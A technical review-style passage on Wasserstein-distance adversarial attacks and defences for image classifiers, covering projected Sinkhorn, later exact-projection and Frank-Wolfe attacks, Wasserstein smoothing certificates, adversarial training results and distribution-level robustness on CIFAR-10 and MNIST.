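The value of ψ increases when the plan's transport cost exceeds ε and decreases when the cost is below ε. The step length t (unrelated to the t above) shrinks when necessary to keep ψ from becoming negative.

Projected Sinkhorn is named after the Sinkhorn iteration, a standard way to compute transport plans between two known images. The Sinkhorn iteration alternately rescales the rows and columns of a table until both sets of totals are correct. In projected Sinkhorn, only the row totals are known in advance. The column totals are the projected image, which the algorithm has to find, so it needs the Lambert function and the multiplier ψ.

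### Two pixels

An invented example with two adjacent pixels illustrates the updates. The original image is (0.8, 0.2), a PGD step has moved it to (0.5, 0.5), and the budget is 0.1. For simplicity, λ is 1 and all multipliers start at zero.

| After | Stays in pixel 1 | Moves 1 → 2 | Moves 2 → 1 | Stays in pixel 2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| First α update | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
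| First β update | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| First ψ update (0 to 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Second α update | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Second β update | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Convergence (ψ ≈ 2.5) | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The first α update makes the rows add up to 0.8 and 0.2. The columns then add up to 0.5 each, as in w, so the first β update changes nothing. But the plan's transport cost is five times the budget, so ψ rises and the two entries that move mass shrink. This changes the row totals, so the next α update corrects them, and the cycle continues.

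The final image is (0.72, 0.28). The exact projection is (0.70, 0.30), which moves the whole budget of 0.1 from the first pixel to the second. The entropy term makes the plan more even, so the algorithm moves 0.09 to the right and 0.01 to the left. The 0.01 moved left cancels 0.01 of the movement to the right, which uses a fifth of the budget without changing the image. The true Wasserstein distance between the original and the result is only 0.08. With λ = 10, this waste almost disappears.

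### Moving brightness only within 5×5 neighbourhoods

Each round of updates must still sum every row and column of the plan. Wong and colleagues cut this work by letting each pixel send brightness only to the 5×5 block around it, so each row has at most 25 nonzero entries. For n pixels and a k×k block, the number of entries to sum falls from n² to at most nk². For one CIFAR-10 channel, it falls from 1,048,576 to at most 25,600, about 41 times fewer. The saving grows with image size, because nk² grows only in proportion to n.

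The cost of a move depends only on its direction and length, so the factors exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) form the same 5×5 table of weights around every pixel. The algorithm can compute the sums by sliding this table across the image, which graphics processors do quickly.

A plan restricted to short moves is still a transport plan, so every image it produces is valid under the full Wasserstein budget. The restriction can only weaken the attack. It rules out moves longer than about 2.8 pixels, which use the most budget per unit of mass moved.

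Wu and colleagues later found that one projection on CIFAR-10 with λ = 3,000 still took about 33 rounds of updates on average. Evaluating the Lambert function, which requires an iterative root-finder for every pixel value, accounted for about 28% of the running time. In *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021) avoided these iterations by running PGD on flows of brightness between neighbouring pixels. In initial experiments, their attack was about 160 times faster than projected Sinkhorn but needed changes about 1.2 times larger.

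### The attack on an undefended network

Wong and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-18, an 18-layer network in which blocks of layers add their output to their input. Its clean accuracy is 94.7%. Wu and colleagues later tested their own attacks on the same network.

The attack starts with a radius of 0.001 and multiplies it by 1.17 after every ten PGD steps, for at most 400 steps. The radius passes 0.01 after about 150 steps and 0.1 after about 300, and it ends near 0.53. At each new radius, the search continues from the image it has already reached instead of restarting from the original. As soon as the network mislabels an image, the attack stops and records the current radius, so one run yields a curve of accuracy against radius.

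Each PGD step moves every pixel value by 0.1, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. This is more than three times the usual L-infinity budget, but the projection then returns the image to the Wasserstein ball (the set of images within the current radius). The projection does not stop pixel values from exceeding 1, so the attack clips them afterwards. Hu and colleagues note that clipping can push an image back out of the ball, though this rarely happened with the original attack.

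At a radius of 0.01, the attack made the network mislabel a quarter of the images. At 0.1, it reduced accuracy to 3%. Wong and colleagues report 76% accuracy at that radius for a network adversarially trained with the same attack.

At a radius of 0.1, the attacker can move 10% of the image's brightness by one pixel, or about 145 units on an average CIFAR-10 image. This changes the image by up to 290 units in total, three times as much as an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows. The result at 0.1 is therefore weak evidence that the network is unusually fragile under the Wasserstein distance. The result at 0.01 is stronger evidence, because the total change there is at most 29 units.

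### Whether the changes follow the shapes in the image

L-infinity attacks often leave a speckled pattern across the whole image, including the background, but Wong and colleagues observed that their Wasserstein perturbations reflected the shapes in the picture. A plausible explanation is that an L-infinity attacker can brighten a black background directly, whereas a Wasserstein attacker has to move brightness from elsewhere in the image. If the background is black, as around a handwritten digit, the only source is the object, and moving brightness far from it uses much of the attacker's budget.

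Wu and colleagues dispute this account and attribute the pattern to the entropy term. When that term dominates, each pixel spreads some of its brightness evenly over its neighbours. In a flat region, every pixel receives about as much as it gives away, so nothing changes. At an edge, the bright side gives away more than it receives. If every pixel in the row (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) sends a tenth of its brightness to each neighbour, the result is (1, 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0). The row changes only at the edge, even though the change does not depend on a classifier.

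They tested the idea with their own attack, which also has an entropy term. With a small entropy term, the attack moved only a few pixels and the changes did not trace any shapes. As they increased the term, the outlines appeared. This is good evidence that a large entropy term is enough to produce the pattern and that Wasserstein attacks do not have to show it. However, to make the outlines clearly visible with projected Sinkhorn, they used steps of 0.01 instead of 0.1 and 1,000 iterations. With steps of 0.1, the changes were often blurry and did not always follow the shapes.

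### Why interval certificates become empty

A certificate proves that no image within the budget changes the label, which a failed attack does not prove. One common method starts with an interval for each pixel that contains every value the attacker could give it. It carries these intervals through the network layer by layer and ends with an interval for each class's score. If the correct class's interval lies entirely above every other class's interval, the attacker cannot change the label.

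Intervals describe an L-infinity attacker's options exactly, because each pixel value may change by up to ε whatever happens to the others.

Wong and colleagues noted that the same approach fails for a Wasserstein ball. An average CIFAR-10 image shows why. At a radius of 0.001, where their attack begins, the attacker can move about 1.45 units of brightness by one pixel. Emptying a pixel value of 0.47 takes 0.47 units, and filling it to 1 takes 0.53 units from its neighbours. Either change is well within the budget, so the interval for that value, and for nearly every other value in the image, is 0 to 1.

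The attacker can make only two or three such changes at once, but the intervals don't include this limit. Together they allow every possible image, including photographs of the other nine classes. No useful classifier gives all of those the same label, so the method can't certify anything. Keeping each interval within 8/255 of the original value would require a Wasserstein radius of about 0.00002.

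*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) avoids the problem by describing a change to an image as a list of brightness flows between neighbouring pixels. In the six-pixel row from the first section, shifting the picture one place to the right sends ⅓ of the brightness across each of the first three gaps between pixels. These flows add up to 1, which is the Wasserstein distance. In two dimensions, the smallest total flow between two images equals the Wasserstein distance if one measures pixel distance along rows and columns. If one uses straight-line distance, the total flow and the Wasserstein distance differ by a factor of at most √2.

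A limit on the Wasserstein distance thus becomes a limit on the sum of the flows, for which researchers already had a certificate. That certificate relies on classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking the most common label. Levine and Feizi add the noise to the flows, so any brightness one pixel loses goes to its neighbour. These changes cancel out inside any patch of the image, and only flows across the patch's border alter its total brightness. The noisy copies remain easier to recognise than copies with independent noise on every pixel. Adding noise to the flows roughly doubled the best median certified radius on MNIST, from 0.0062 to 0.0132.

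The CIFAR-10 certificates are valid but tiny. The best noise level gave a classifier with 77.57% clean accuracy and a median certified radius of 0.000223. For half of the test images, the predicted label was correct and guaranteed not to change within that radius, apart from a small chance of error from random sampling. On an average image, this radius covers moving about a third of one unit of brightness by one pixel.

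Wegel and colleagues used the same flows without noise. Turning flows into an image is a linear operation, so one can absorb it into the network's first layer and certify the result with existing software. On 100 MNIST images and a three-layer network, their certified radii were about four times those of a smoothed classifier of similar accuracy. However, the software works poorly on deep networks, and they did not test one as deep as the ResNet-18.

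### How close the attack comes to the worst case

Levine and Feizi found that their MNIST classifier withstood the original Wasserstein attack at radii about a hundred times larger than those they could certify. Either the certified radii were much too small or the attack was much too weak, and they called for work on both certificates and attacks.

The experiments of Wong and colleagues could not settle this. They examined how λ and neighbourhood size affect the attack, but they did not compare their projection, which they describe in the published abstract as approximate, with an exact one. The radius recorded for each image shows that a harmful change exists within that distance, but a much smaller change might also have worked.

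Wu and colleagues tested Projected Sinkhorn on two random 400-pixel images that were 0.797 apart in Wasserstein distance. Projecting the second image onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the first should give a distance of exactly 0.5, but the method gave distances between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on λ. With a radius of 1, the second image was already inside the ball and should not have changed, but the method moved it to a distance between 0.356 and 0.555. Larger values of λ gave results closer to the correct distances but needed more iterations, and the largest caused numerical errors.

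The cause is the same waste as in the two-pixel example, on a larger scale. Wu and colleagues explain that when w is already close to the original image, the term for its distance from z is so small that the entropy term dominates. A rough estimate for CIFAR-10 supports this. With λ = 3,000 and an image of average brightness, undoing a whole PGD step adds only about 0.02 to the distance term, while spreading brightness evenly over nearby pixels, up to a budget of 0.1, lowers the entropy term by about 0.5. The algorithm therefore gains far more by spreading brightness than by preserving the step meant to fool the network.

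This also explains why the attack needs such large steps. When Wu and colleagues used small steps, accuracy barely fell, because every projection moved the image back towards the original. Large steps overcome this but make the search erratic.

According to Hu and colleagues, images from the original attack often use less than half of their Wasserstein budget. Wu and colleagues measured an even lower share on 100 MNIST images, where the average distance from the original image was 0.11 with a permitted radius of 0.5. If the attack used the same share of its budget on CIFAR-10, images produced at a radius of 0.1 would lie only about 0.02 from the originals.

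## Stronger Wasserstein attacks and the defences they retested

The original attack wastes much of its budget, so robust accuracies measured with it are probably too high. In 2020, two groups built stronger attacks. Hu and colleagues kept projected Sinkhorn but added a limit on pixel values and changed the gradient step. Wu and colleagues dropped projected Sinkhorn and searched directly over transport plans. Both groups attacked the CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained and found it much less robust than it had seemed.

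### Keeping pixel values in range

Hu and colleagues allow only images that keep the original total brightness and have every pixel value between 0 and 1. The brightness condition rules out the dimming trick from the first section.

The second condition replaces the clipping in the original attack. Clipping removes all brightness above 1, which can greatly increase the Wasserstein distance from the original image. Suppose a pixel of value 0.9 near the centre of a CIFAR-10 image receives 0.3 units of brightness from the pixels beside it. The distance is then 0.3. Clipping removes 0.2 of those units, and rescaling the image to its old total spreads them over all the other pixels, which are about 12 pixels away on average. This raises the distance to about 2.5.

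This mattered little while the attack used only part of its budget. After Hu and colleagues strengthened the attack enough to use the full budget, clipped images exceeded it by 50% on average and sometimes by more than 200%.

Their solution is to build the upper limit into the projection, as the constraint

zⱼ ≤ r, where r = 1 / (total brightness of the original image)

The projection works on images that add up to 1, and r is the size of a full-strength pixel value on that scale. The constraint gives each pixel another multiplier, φⱼ, and changes the formula for the projected image:

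zⱼ = wⱼ − (βⱼ + φⱼ)/λ, with φⱼ = max(0, λ(wⱼ − r) − βⱼ)

If the old formula gives a value below r, φⱼ is zero and the value stays the same. If it gives a value above r, φⱼ lowers it to exactly r. The transport plan must still deliver all of the brightness, so the excess goes to other pixels.

The extra constraint raised the attack's running time on an undefended MNIST network from 34 to 78 minutes. Hu and colleagues reduced it to 38 minutes by starting each projection from the multipliers of the previous one.

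### Larger steps in a better direction

Wong and colleagues changed every pixel value by 0.1 in each step. Hu and colleagues measured the step as a share of the image's total brightness and set the largest change to a single pixel value at 6%. In an average colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 29 units, far above the maximum pixel value. The projection brings the image back into range, so the step mainly has to be large enough to outweigh the entropy term.

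They also replaced the sign of the gradient with the gradient itself, scaled so that its largest entry matches the step size. A sign step changes every pixel by the same amount, however little the pixel affects the loss. This does no harm under an L-infinity constraint, because each pixel has its own limit. But a Wasserstein constraint sets one limit for all the pixels together, and a sign step probably uses much of it on pixels that hardly affect the loss.

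Hu and colleagues tested the two changes on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Wong and colleagues. The table gives the network's robust accuracy in percent and lists each budget as ε multiplied by the number of pixels.

| ε × pixels | Original attack | With larger steps | With larger steps along the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82 | 81 | 76 |
| 10 | 82 | 80 | 68 |
| 20 | 82 | 78 | 58 |
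| 50 | 82 | 70 | 35 |
| 100 | 82 | 55 | 20 |
| 200 | 81 | 23 | 9 |
| 500 | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 77 | 0 | 0 |

The original attack barely affects this network, even at a budget of 500. Larger steps alone are enough to defeat the network at that budget. The direction matters more at small budgets. At a budget of 50, larger steps lower the accuracy by 12 points, and the new direction lowers it by another 35.

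### Exact projection onto the permitted plans

Wu and colleagues removed the source of the waste. They treat the transport plan Π, not the image, as the thing to optimise:

maximise ℓ(Πᵀ1, y) over Π ≥ 0, subject to Π1 = x and ⟨Π, C⟩ ≤ δ

Here δ is ε times the total brightness of the original image x. The attacked image is the plan's column totals, Πᵀ1, so the constraint that linked the plan to a separate image z is no longer needed. The gradient is also easy to compute, because brightness that arrives at pixel j has the same effect wherever it came from. Every entry in column j of the plan therefore has the same gradient as pixel j.

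After a gradient step, the plan G usually breaks the constraints, so the attack needs the nearest plan that satisfies them. The row totals are easy to restore because each row can be corrected separately. The attack subtracts the same number from every entry in a row and sets negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the row adds up to its required total. This is a projection onto a simplex, the set of non-negative lists with a fixed total.

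The limit on transport cost is the only constraint that links the rows. Wu and colleagues handle it with a single multiplier μ, which penalises distance as ψ does in projected Sinkhorn. For a given μ, they subtract μCᵢⱼ from each entry of G and project the rows. If the resulting plan's transport cost exceeds δ, μ is too low. Otherwise, it is high enough. They find the right value by bisection, repeatedly testing the middle of a range and keeping the half that contains the answer.

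In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the original image is (0.8, 0.2) and the budget is 0.1. The starting plan leaves all brightness in place. Suppose the loss rises if the first pixel darkens and the second brightens, and one step changes each entry by 0.3. The rows of G are then (0.5, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0.5). The second row must add up to 0.2 and becomes (0, 0.2) for any μ ≥ 0. The first row must add up to 0.8, and the amount moved to the second pixel is 0.3 − μ/2, or zero if that is negative. A formula from Wu and colleagues bounds the right μ between 0 and 1.8.

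| Attempt | μ | Moves 1 → 2 | Compared with the budget | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0 | below | 0 to 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.075 | below | 0 to 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0.188 | above | 0.225 to 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.338 | 0.131 | above | 0.338 to 0.450 |
| 5 | 0.394 | 0.103 | above | 0.394 to 0.450 |
| Convergence | 0.400 | 0.100 | equal | |

The result is (0.70, 0.30), which uses the whole budget. Projected Sinkhorn stopped at (0.72, 0.28).

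Each attempt halves the range, so the error shrinks at a predictable rate. The search took 15 attempts on CIFAR-10. Projected Sinkhorn needed an average of 33 rounds at its published setting and 79 at a more accurate one, and each round took five to seven times as long as one attempt of the search.

### Searching without a projection

The second attack from Wu and colleagues uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which needs no projection at all. In each round it treats the loss as if it were linear and finds the permitted plan Π̂ with the highest predicted loss. It then moves part of the way there:

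Π(t+1) = (1 − η)Π(t) + ηΠ̂, with η = 2/(t + 1)

A mixture of two permitted plans is also permitted, because its row totals stay correct and its cost lies between those of the two plans, so the search stays within the budget.

One can again find Π̂ by putting a penalty μ on distance. Each pixel then sends all of its brightness to the destination with the best balance of predicted gain and distance penalty. However, at the correct μ some pixels have two equally good destinations, and the rule doesn't determine how to split their brightness. Wu and colleagues give an example in which one pixel holds all the brightness, its neighbour is empty and the budget is 0.5. The best plan moves half of the brightness, but at the correct μ staying and moving are equally good, so a tiny rounding error can make all of it move, which uses twice the budget.

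They solve this with an entropy term, which replaces the all-or-nothing choice with a smooth one:

Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ · exp(−(Hᵢⱼ + μCᵢⱼ)/γ) / Σₖ exp(−(Hᵢₖ + μCᵢₖ)/γ)

Hᵢⱼ is the gradient at pixel j with its sign reversed, so a low value marks a good destination. In the example, the two destinations score the same and each receives half. The constant γ sets the smoothing. At the usual value of 0.001, a pixel sends nearly all its mass to its best destination unless another is almost as good. The shape-following patterns from the previous section appeared at γ = 10.

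The amount of smoothing does not affect how fast the search for μ converges, unlike in projected Sinkhorn. One round of this search runs two to three times faster than a round of the exact projection, which has to sort the entries of each row.

### The undefended network under each attack

Wu and colleagues ran all the attacks on the undefended ResNet-18 from Wong and colleagues. The table gives its robust accuracy in percent. A larger λ means a weaker entropy term.

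| ε | Projected Sinkhorn, λ = 3,000 | Projected Sinkhorn, λ = 10,000 | PGD with exact projection | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 93.0 | 89.9 | 30.3 | 33.5 |
| 0.002 | 91.3 | 84.5 | 10.5 | 13.6 |
| 0.003 | 89.5 | 78.3 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.004 | 87.6 | 71.9 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.005 | 85.7 | 65.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

At ε = 0.005, the attack with exact projection reduces accuracy to 3.4%, while a tuned version of the older attack, projected Sinkhorn, reduces it only to 65.6%. At the published setting of λ = 3,000, projected Sinkhorn leaves accuracy at 85.7%, and at λ = 20,000 it fails with numerical errors. Wong and colleagues had needed a radius of 0.1, 20 times as large, to reduce the same network's accuracy to 3%.

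Even 3.4% is probably too high, because neither new attack keeps pixel values below 1 during the search. Wu and colleagues enforce that limit only at the end, by projecting the finished plan onto the set of plans that respect it. This correction weakens the attack, since accuracy at ε = 0.005 was only 0.2% before it. A search that respected the limit throughout might find adversarial images that are lost in the correction. Projected Sinkhorn had no such correction in this comparison, so the true gap between the old and new attacks may be wider than the table shows.

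The correction can also distort a robustness curve. On one defended MNIST network, accuracy under the corrected Frank-Wolfe attack rose from 4.8% at ε = 0.1 to 39.6% at ε = 0.5. True robustness cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget includes every change a smaller one allows. On CIFAR-10, where few pixels are near full brightness, accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew.

### Adversarial training against Wasserstein attacks

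Wong and colleagues trained their defended network with a version of their attack that needs less computation. This version runs for at most 50 steps while the radius grows, from 0.01 to 0.38 according to Wu and colleagues, and the network trains on the first altered image it misclassifies. The trained network had a clean accuracy of 80.7% and a robust accuracy of 76% at a radius of 0.1.

Wu and colleagues trained a network with up to 30 rounds of Frank-Wolfe and a fixed ε of 0.005, then compared it with the released version of the earlier network.

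| Accuracy in percent | Undefended | Trained by Wong and colleagues | Trained by Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.8 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, λ = 10,000 | 65.6 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| PGD with exact projection | 3.4 | 42.2 | 56.8 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 3.7 | 41.2 | 62.6 |

All attacks in this table have a budget of 0.005. The newer network's lowest accuracy under attack is 56.8%, against 41.2% for the older one, and its clean accuracy is also slightly higher. If the networks had been tested only with projected Sinkhorn, the older one would have looked more robust.

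The older network's 41.2% is still far above the undefended network's 3.4%. Training on a weak attack therefore gave it some protection at small budgets, even though Hu and colleagues' attack defeats it at large ones.

On MNIST, training on the weak attack, projected Sinkhorn, made a network more vulnerable to the attack that uses exact projection. At ε = 0.1, the exact-projection attack reduced an undefended network to 63.4% accuracy and the network trained by Wong and colleagues to 1.1%. The same defended network scored 95.0% under projected Sinkhorn, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it overfitted to the attack used in training. Their own network kept at least 92.5% accuracy at the same ε.

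The newer CIFAR-10 network may also overfit slightly to Frank-Wolfe, the attack used in its training. Its accuracy is 62.6% under Frank-Wolfe and 56.8% under the exact projection, whereas the two attacks are almost equally strong on the older network. The 56.8% figure was reported by the group that trained the network, and it covers only small budgets. Training at larger budgets may be difficult. Wu and colleagues trained on MNIST at ε = 0.3, but their attempts at 0.4 and 0.5 collapsed.

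### Converting budgets between the papers

Both groups attacked the same released CIFAR-10 network, so it should be possible to compare the attacks' strength once ε is converted to a common scale. Frank-Wolfe reduced the network's accuracy to 41.2% at ε = 0.005. Hu and colleagues add up the three colour channels, so this budget is about 0.015 on their scale. In their tables, they also multiply ε by the number of pixels, but they don't state whether they count 1,024 pixels per image or 3,072 (one for each colour value).

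With 1,024 pixels, the budget becomes about 15. At that budget, the attack from Hu and colleagues leaves accuracy between 58% and 68%, so Frank-Wolfe would be far stronger. With 3,072, the budget becomes about 46. Their attack leaves accuracy at roughly 38% there, so the two attacks would be about equally strong.

Results for the original attack help show which pixel count to use. Wong and colleagues reported 76% accuracy under that attack at a radius of 0.1. With 3,072 pixels, that radius corresponds to about 920 in the tables of Hu and colleagues, where the same attack leaves accuracy between 77% and 80%, probably close to 77%. With 1,024 pixels, it corresponds to about 310, where accuracy stays above 80%. The larger count fits better, so the two new attacks are probably similarly strong. This check is rough because the groups may have run the original attack with different settings.

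### A defended network whose accuracy stops falling

Hu and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network on their own attack, increasing the attack's budget a hundredfold during training. The network's clean accuracy is 84.4%. The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of this network and of an MNIST network trained in the same way.

| ε × pixels | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81 | 52 |
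| 200 | 67 | 43 |
| 400 | 41 | 43 |
| 800 | 14 | 43 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 43 |

As expected, the MNIST network loses accuracy as the budget grows, until almost none is left. The CIFAR-10 network loses nine points as the budget rises from 100 to 200, then shows no measurable loss while the budget grows eightfold.

The plateau probably appears because the attack stops finding harmful changes that exist. About 900 of the 10,000 test images have their smallest harmful change between budgets of 100 and 200. If the plateau were real, almost none would have theirs between 200 and 1,600, which is hard to believe. Failure at very large budgets is a symptom of gradient masking.

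The attack does work at large budgets, reducing the accuracy of Wong and colleagues' network to 1% at 500 and that of the defended MNIST network to 1% at 1,600. The cause therefore seems to lie in how the attack interacts with this particular network. Training may have shaped the loss around some images so that the gradient does not help the attack find adversarial examples, much as Wong and colleagues' network learned to resist only projected Sinkhorn.

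Hu and colleagues varied the step size from 0.02 to 0.08, and the accuracy plateau stayed between 42% and 44%, so a badly chosen step size does not explain it. But all of these runs used the same kind of step and projection, so they could all fail for the same reason. A different loss, a gradient-free search or the attacks from Wu and colleagues would be a better test. Measuring how far the attacked images lie from the originals would also help. If that distance stopped growing at a budget of 200, the attack was not using any budget above 200.

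A later attack, from Subramanyam's *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense*, supports the suspicion. It reduced the same network's accuracy from 84.38% to 0.0% and that of Wong and colleagues' network from 81.68% to 0.67%. The attack uses gradients, so the first network's gradients are still useful for at least some attacks.

But these results do not give the network's accuracy within Hu and colleagues' budget. Subramanyam uses unbalanced transport, in which the plan's row and column totals only have to match the two images approximately. Total brightness can therefore change, and Subramanyam notes that the distance is not comparable with those in the earlier papers. The attack also takes ten gradient steps of size 0.02. If these are sign steps, together they could change a pixel value by as much as 0.2, and Carlini and colleagues warn that noise of that size makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

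The 52% at a budget of 100 is thus the more informative figure for this network, though it too is only an upper limit. We can learn very little about robustness from the 43% at 1,600. Hu and colleagues describe the radius that their training can defend as too small, since the network gained little protection against most everyday distortions, such as shifts and rotations.

### Noise on the flows between pixels

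Wasserstein smoothing, the method of Levine and Feizi from the previous section, comes with a guarantee. It takes a vote among copies of the image with noisy brightness flows, and the certified radius follows from how often the most common label wins:

ρ = (σ/4) · ln( p / (1 − p) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each flow, and p is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label. The formula already includes the factor of √2 needed for straight-line distances between pixels.

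If p is 0.5, the radius is zero, because a tiny perturbation could change the predicted class. With σ = 0.0002 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.00005 × 4.6, or 0.00023. The median certificate at this noise level is 0.000223, so the classifier correctly labels nearly 99% of the noisy copies of an image with that certificate.

More noise increases σ but makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers p. Levine and Feizi tried five noise levels on CIFAR-10.

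| Noise σ | Clean accuracy in percent | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 87.01 | 0.000101 |
| 0.0001 | 83.39 | 0.000179 |
| 0.0002 | 77.57 | 0.000223 |
| 0.0005 | 68.75 | 0.000209 |
| 0.001 | 61.65 | 0.000127 |

The best median radius is less than a quarter of 0.001, the smallest budget that Wu and colleagues tested. The number of noisy copies also limits the certified radius. Levine and Feizi classify 10,000 copies per certificate and require 95% confidence, so p can be no higher than about 0.9997 even if every copy receives the same label. At σ = 0.0002, this limits the radius to roughly 0.0004 for any image. More copies would raise this limit only slowly, because the radius grows with the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

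Levine and Feizi also attacked their smoothed classifier, using the original attack on 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images. Because the classifier's output depends on random noise, they averaged the gradient over 128 noisy copies of each image at each step. The smoothed classifier did much better than an undefended network but worse than the one Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained.

That ranking depends on the weak attack. Hu et al. and Wu et al. retested adversarially trained networks but not smoothed ones, so it is unclear which defence is better under a strong attack. The certificates remain valid against any future attack, and at budgets below about 0.0002 they are the only guarantee among these results.

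### Image-level attacks since 2021

Little work on image-level Wasserstein attacks has followed. Wegel and colleagues tested their flow-based attack only in preliminary experiments on greyscale digits. Subramanyam lists *Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (2021) among the few other attacks based on this distance. *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* (2021) describes an attack that alters features inside an image-generating network while keeping the Wasserstein distance to the original image small. This attack does not set a budget in advance, so its results do not give robust accuracy at a given ε.

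The stronger attacks did not immediately replace the original one. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022), which tests methods for recovering the clean image from an attacked one, still uses Wong and colleagues' settings (a radius of 0.1 and 400 steps) on part of ImageNet. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) extends Wasserstein attacks to time series.

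More recent CIFAR-10 work with the Wasserstein distance, including *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) and the 2025 paper by Le and colleagues, is mostly about attacks on the test set as a whole.

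## Wasserstein attacks on the whole test set

The Wasserstein distance can also measure how far an attacker has moved a whole test set. Each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images has a weight of 1/10,000, and the attack moves this weight from original images to altered ones. In this distribution-level attack, how much a move adds to the Wasserstein distance depends on how much the two images differ. The CIFAR-10 experiments mostly measure that difference with the L-infinity distance, so they use both distances.

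The Wasserstein distance of order p between the original test set P and the attacked test set Q is

W_p(P, Q) = min ( average of dᵖ )^(1/p), over all transport plans from P to Q

where d is the distance that each bit of weight travels. A move to an image with a different correct label has infinite cost, so the attacker can change pictures but not labels. Any Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε is allowed.

With p = 1, the budget limits the average of the distances. An attacker with ε = 8/255 could leave half the images alone and change every pixel value in the other half by 16/255. A higher p penalises large changes more heavily. With p = 2, moving an image twice as far uses four times as much of the budget, so the same attacker could change the other half by only about 11/255.

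With p = ∞, the Wasserstein distance is the farthest that any weight travels. Every image then has its own limit of ε, as in the ordinary per-image attack, and leaving one image unchanged does not let the attacker change another by more. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2023) shows that the worst-case loss at p = ∞ is the one in Mądry and colleagues' objective for adversarial training. The standard L-infinity test is therefore a special case of the distribution-level test. For the same ε, every attack allowed at p = ∞ is also allowed at p = 2, and p = 1 allows more still.

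### Four images

Suppose a classifier labels all four images in a test set correctly. The smallest L-infinity changes that would make it misclassify them are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09, and the budget is 0.03.

With a separate limit for each image, the attacker breaks the first two images and can't break the others, which leaves 50% accuracy.

With p = 1, the average distance may be at most 0.03, so the four distances may add up to at most 0.12. Getting the first three images misclassified takes 0.07, which leaves 0.05. The fourth image needs 0.09, so the attacker can move only 5/9 of its weight to the altered version and must leave 4/9 on the original. In practice, this would mean showing the altered version five times out of nine. Accuracy falls to ¼ × 4/9, or about 11%.

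With p = 2, the squared distances can total at most 4 × 0.03² = 0.0036. The first three images use 0.0021. The remaining 0.0015 covers about 19% of the fourth image, whose squared distance is 0.0081.

| Order | What the budget limits | Images broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = ∞ | Every single distance | 2 | 50% |
| p = 2 | The average squared distance | 3.19 | 20% |
| p = 1 | The average distance | 3.56 | 11% |

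Splitting an image makes a big difference here only because there are few images. The best attack splits at most one image, which changes accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set by no more than 0.01 percentage points.

The best strategy is to start with the images that need the smallest change to be misclassified and continue until the budget runs out. This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity and may cut the last item to fit. Le and colleagues credit Nam Ho-Nguyen and Stephen Wright with this view of the attack. The hard part is finding the smallest change that causes each image to be misclassified. If a search misses it, the attacker uses more of the budget than necessary on that image and has less left for the rest.

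### From robust training to an attack

The idea of a shared budget comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst distribution near the training data instead of for the data alone:

min over θ of max over Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[ ℓ ]

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, applied this to deep networks. Because the inner maximum is intractable for an arbitrary budget, they replaced the limit with a penalty. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, write the attacker's goal in this version as

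max over z of ℓ(z) − λ‖z − x‖², separately for each image x

Here λ is the penalty per unit of squared distance. Once λ is fixed, the images no longer share a distance budget, so the attacker can treat each one separately. If λ is high enough, each of these problems has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. But Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues point out that such a high λ keeps the altered images very close to the originals, so training on them offers little more protection than ordinary training. At lower, more useful values of λ, there may be many peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one.

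Bai and colleagues kept the fixed budget and calculated how the worst-case loss V grows while ε is small:

V(ε) ≈ V(0) + ε · Υ, where Υ = ( average of gᵢ^q )^(1/q) and 1/p + 1/q = 1

V(0) is the average loss on the original images, and gᵢ is how fast the loss at image i can rise per unit of distance. For the L-infinity distance, gᵢ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because the loss rises fastest when every pixel value moves in the direction of its gradient's sign.

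The formula comes from dividing up the budget. Moving image i by a distance dᵢ raises its loss by about dᵢgᵢ. The attacker wants the highest average of dᵢgᵢ for a given average of dᵢᵖ, and the best choice is

dᵢ = ε · (gᵢ/Υ)^(q−1)

For p = ∞, q is 1 and the exponent is 0, so every image moves by ε, which gives the fast gradient sign method. For p = 2, q is also 2, so each image moves in proportion to its steepness.

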